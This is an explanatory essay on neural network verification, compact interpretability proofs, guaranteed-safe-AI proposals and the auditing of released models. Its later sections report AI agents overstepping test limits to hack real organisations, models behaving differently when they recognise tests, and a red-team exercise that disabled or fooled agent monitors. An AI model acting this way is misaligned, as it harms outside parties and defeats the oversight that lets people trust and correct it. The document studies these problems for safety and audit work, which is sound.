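A trained network is a fixed series of calculations, so a claim about its output is a mathematical statement that someone could prove. One such claim is that an image classifier will give a picture the same label if none of its colour values changes by more than one brightness level. Testing can't establish this, because even a tiny picture with 3,072 colour values has more than $10^{1465}$ variants in which each value goes up by one level, goes down by one or stays the same.

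A verifier works with whole ranges of inputs instead. It calculates the range that each neuron's activation can take, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, until it reaches the output. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

The value of $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's activation lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference therefore seems to range from $0-0.5=-0.5$ to $1-0=1$.

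The true range is 0 to 0.5. For $y$ to reach −0.5, the first neuron would have to be at 0, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.5, while the second was at 0.5, which requires $x$ to be 1. Interval bounds don't account for both neurons receiving the same $x$. They are still sound, meaning that the true range always lies inside them, so they prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, but they are too loose to prove that it is never negative.

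The looseness can grow quickly with depth. Suppose each layer takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a+b$ and $a-b$, plus constants large enough that ReLU changes nothing. If $a$ and $b$ each vary over a range of width $w$, interval bounds double the width at every layer, giving $4w$ after two. But apart from the constants, two layers turn $a$ and $b$ into $2a$ and $2b$, which each have a width of only $2w$. The bounds therefore get looser by a factor of two every two layers, and after 20 layers they are about 1,000 times too wide.

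### What tighter bounds cost

A better method is to bound each neuron with straight lines that still depend on $x$. Between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is never more than $x$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is never less than $x-0.5$. Subtracting gives

$$y \le x-(x-0.5) = 0.5,$$

which is the true maximum. A similar pair of lines gives

$$y \ge (0.5x-0.25) - 0.5x = -0.25.$$

That is closer to the truth than −0.5 but still not exact. To get the exact range, the verifier can split the problem at $x=0.5$. Below that point both neurons are off and $y$ is 0, and above it both are on and $y$ is $x-0.5$. Combining the two cases gives a range for $y$ of exactly 0 to 0.5.

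Splitting can take a lot of computation because every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Verifiers use "branch and bound" to avoid checking most of them individually, dropping a whole group of cases as soon as the bounds prove the property for every case in it.

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of what neurons have in common, by writing them as sums of shared terms (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same kind of trade-off with zonotopes, since limiting the number of terms makes the calculation faster but less precise.

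### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The time limit averaged about two minutes and 20 seconds per problem.

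| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label when colour values change by up to one level |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | A picture keeps its label under small changes |
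| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when between one and all of its 150,528 values change |

Transformers are the type of network behind language models. The vision transformers in the table had only two or three layers, which their designers had simplified to make the networks easier to verify. They labelled about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Qwen3-32B has about 400,000 times as many weights as these networks. The competition also had a language benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into numbers and a classifier with about 4,000 weights takes those numbers as input. The verifier checks only the classifier.

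Size is only part of the difficulty. One of the competition's benchmarks came from running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems involving six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the problems. Widening one classifier raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, while widening another made almost no difference.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Unlike Lean proofs, most of these results don't come with a proof that a small kernel can check, though the organisers hope to require one eventually. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

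Researchers can already apply verifiers to individual layers of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to check sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for part of a model. They first showed that rewording a prompt can change the features an auditor sees. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the features for a request about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

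Ladner and Althoff then calculated how far a stand-in could differ from the real layer for any choice of synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers until the features were probably no longer meaningful. Retraining one autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay active when words were replaced with synonyms. This is partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to such changes. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

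### Understanding can shorten a proof

Someone who notices that $2x-1$ is twice $x-0.5$ can find the range of the two-neuron network more quickly, without splitting the problem into cases. The first neuron's activation is always twice the second's, so $y$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all, without anyone understanding the model.

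The researchers then worked out how the models did the task. Each model's single attention head attended much more to larger numbers and copied whatever it attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. The researchers used facts like these to write shorter proofs that a model's accuracy was at least a certain level.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
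|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head treats larger numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on how the parts of such a model combine. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees much less.

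The guarantee falls for much the same reason that interval bounds are loose. The third proof saves time by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately, even if no single input could produce them all. Gross and colleagues recovered some of the loss by separating each part's average effect from its variation. Without this step, the proof guaranteed only 34.9%.

Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be stronger for models that matched their explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test explanations, since an explanation that merely sounds plausible won't produce a short proof with a strong guarantee.

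But a good explanation may not produce one either. The scores that determine what a head attends to come from multiplying several matrices, and a simplified description of each matrix is slightly wrong. Unless researchers know how these small errors combine, a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. In this experiment, this assumption made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't add up in this way.

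Their method also required people to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l ,$$

where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify an earlier error and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. If $K_l$ is 2, the inherited error can double at every layer. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

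### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs to control what powerful AI does in the world. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance, since users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. Their proposal has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
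- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The first two parts must state what is to be proved, as the twenty lines did for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis meant, but there is no agreed formal definition of good behaviour. Even a simple specification can leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting program return items in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm", and what it means to cause it, are hard to define formally.

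In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs need fully specified rules, which chemistry and biology do not have, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data would be very hard.

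Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be incomplete as long as its predictions are true. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact value. Engineers could also monitor the system in use and switch to a trusted backup if the world stopped matching the model.

This is the same idea as sound bounds on a neuron and has the same weakness. A world model that allowed people to react in any way to any message would be sound, but nobody could use it to prove that a message was harmless. A narrower model would need reliable limits on human behaviour. One of Ammann's readers asked how anyone could produce such limits, or specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

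Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, agrees that verifying a large transformer directly is probably impractical. He suggests placing a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI can compute its answer by any method, but it has to supply a proof that the answer meets a specification, and the gatekeeper blocks anything without a valid proof. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper's check wouldn't involve any biology, because the board would already have decided which sequences were safe.

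Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the proposal, calls it "vaporware". He complains that its supporters cite narrow, well-understood settings to show that it is feasible, and general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. One supporter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it.

The Riemann proof supports one part of Omohundro's case, his expectation that AI would become very good at finding formal proofs. Gatekeepers could therefore be practical wherever people can write down what is allowed, as with a list of DNA sequences or precisely defined software. But even with a better theorem prover, people still have to decide what to prove. Checking ChatGPT against a formal specification that left out flattery would have missed its sycophancy in 2025, just as OpenAI's launch tests did.

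## Who audits released models, and with what access?

No developer can yet prove that a large model is safe, so the decision to release one is based on tests and on arguments about what the results mean. Developers run most of the tests themselves. Outside auditors check some of the results, usually on terms the developer sets.

### What developers check before release

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities and its results in safety tests. Anthropic also published risk reports in February and August 2026, arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

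AI does much of the testing for unwanted behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reported that its automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misbehaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Misbehaviour here includes deceiving users and helping them misuse the model. Such assessments use investigator agents like the one in Petri. The models' system card also mentions problems in some areas of child safety, which Anthropic handled mainly by changing the system prompt while it worked on a fix in training.

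The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then saw much worse behaviour in a test of Mythos 5's hacking skills. The task, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

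The two results are compatible, because an average over many scenarios can stay low even when a model behaves badly in one kind of setting. Similarly, two of Anthropic's three planted saboteurs didn't stand out in the average scores. But nobody could have predicted 9 runs in 43 from the June result.

Interpretability plays a smaller part in these checks. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. Reading its answers alone would not have shown how much its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. People still read the worst-scoring transcripts and judge what the evidence as a whole shows.

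### Claude as a reader of Claude's transcripts

The AI that checks a model often comes from the same developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person more than 750 working years at ten minutes each.

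The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

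Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make more similar mistakes than models from different developers, so Claude may overlook the kinds of misbehaviour it is prone to itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude.

Developers have sometimes tested each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, publishing the results that August. Developers also ask outsiders to test models before release. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro to AISI and several specialist companies in late 2025, and METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

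These evaluations can be brief. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, the interface programmers use to send a model inputs and receive its outputs. Anthropic let METR see the model's written reasoning and interview one employee, supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, and answered a questionnaire. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

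### METR's review of the August risk report

The August report covers Anthropic's models up to July 15, 2026, including Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in the February report. It supports this rating with eight claims, including that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop milder kinds from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

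In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

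METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication.

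Reading a company's own account can expose gaps in its argument but is a poor way to check its facts. METR's reason for agreeing also stops applying once a model is capable enough. METR had already been unable to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities when it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June (METR, 2026). It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly based on information from Anthropic.

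The evidence was better on the abilities that matter most for hidden misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an early-2026 study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start running without permission inside a company, but couldn't hide this on a significant scale from an active investigation. It expected more robust attempts to become substantially more plausible within months.

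METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

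### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to produce a forbidden answer, instead of trying thousands of prompts by hand. The auditor can also examine activations, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information such as the training data, the code, and the developer's own test results.

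| Access | What it lets an auditor do | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Run tests through an API | That the model does something under the tested conditions |
| Weights and activations | Calculate attacks, alter activations, train the model further | Whether a behaviour depends on something inside the model |
| Training data and code | Search the data, retrain without parts of it | Where a fault came from |
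| Staff, logs and internal tools | Question people, test safeguards in place | Whether the company's controls work as described |

Results from auditing games mostly support Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need access to training data, which all the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 game had. The evidence for access to weights and activations is more mixed, because AuditBench's investigator agent did slightly worse with white-box tools on the models that were hardest to audit.

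Tests of outputs can also mislead because a model's answers may depend on who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce varied who a model seemed to be talking to while keeping the task the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot.

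The last row of the table covers questions that testing the model alone can't answer. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and an AI agent usually has to plan in writing.

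In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reports that he and more than 30 other researchers published a framework for these audits at the same time. That paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to information that isn't public.

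The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system and roughly matches the outside testing that companies already allowed. Level 4 is continuous and should hold up even against deliberate deception. Brundage and his co-authors want it to be good enough to verify a treaty between countries. The levels differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust as well as how much the auditor can see.

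### Finding the cause of an incident

After a serious failure, an auditor has to explain what happened and why. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

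An investigation of this kind would first establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

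For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data, retraining the model and comparing its behaviour. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they traced Tülu 3's false corrections to particular examples. With an agent, investigators would also have to repeat the situation many times. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, and if a retrained version did so in 4 of 43, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the proportions were the same over ten times as many runs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even then, a single retrained model might differ for reasons unrelated to the missing data, because training is partly random.

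The investigation that followed was narrower than this. Investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but they had no access to the research model that most of the agents ran on, so they could not rerun those agents in similar situations to find out what made the difference.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how much these investigators and reviewers could see. Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators could come closer to understanding the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic wants evaluators to have the right expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six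 members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive information.

That exception proved important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible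 interpretations.

The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, considers redaction more a political and commercial question than a technical one. Both worry that auditors who share an office with the staff will come to adopt the staff's point of view, which Edwards calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo believes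 auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless as none if nobody explains them. Auditors probably can't get that access without spending a lot of time with the staff. Rotating the auditors, or having a second group review their work, might reduce the risk of capture.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge how well the evaluators had done, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She acknowledges that her team published its methods in the Hugging Face case but not its prompts or code.

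### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including the source code, so a developer no longer has complete control over who inspects its models.

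The Act doesn't explicitly require these companies to hire outside auditors. But companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

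Article 14 of the Act requires AI systems for high-risk uses to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret and override a system's output and stop the system, and they must be made aware of automation bias. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do this assessment internally, although Fortune (2026) describes it as external. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

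The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them because the supporting technical standards were late. Under the proposal, the rules would apply no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not change the timetable for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

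California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company that used none can comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports, but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Britain has no law requiring developers to submit their models for an audit, and AISI tests them by agreement.

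### Audits by people who don't know the internals

The people who oversee high-risk systems under the EU's rules will often be doctors or loan officers, and few of them will understand how the models work internally. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a system for such experts. They could ask it about a model's behaviour and then instruct it to correct that behaviour, without needing to understand the model's internals.

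Under Barez's proposal, a doctor might ask whether a diagnostic model relies too heavily on a patient's sex. The system would turn the question into hypotheses about the model's internals, test them, locate the parts responsible and explain the result in medical terms. If the doctor asked for a correction, the system would predict the side effects of an edit, make it and check the outcome. Barez divides this work into eight research questions and plans to try the approach on three problems: checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, predicting new abilities during training, and mapping how existing abilities combine.

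Several of the agenda's proposed steps have gone badly in earlier experiments, such as Hase and colleagues' attempt to use a fact's location to guide editing and Basu's attempt to steer a model's medical answers. Requiring the system to predict side effects is a sensible response, because researchers can compare the predictions with what happens. A doctor could tell whether the model's diagnoses had improved, but would have to trust the system about what else the edit had changed.
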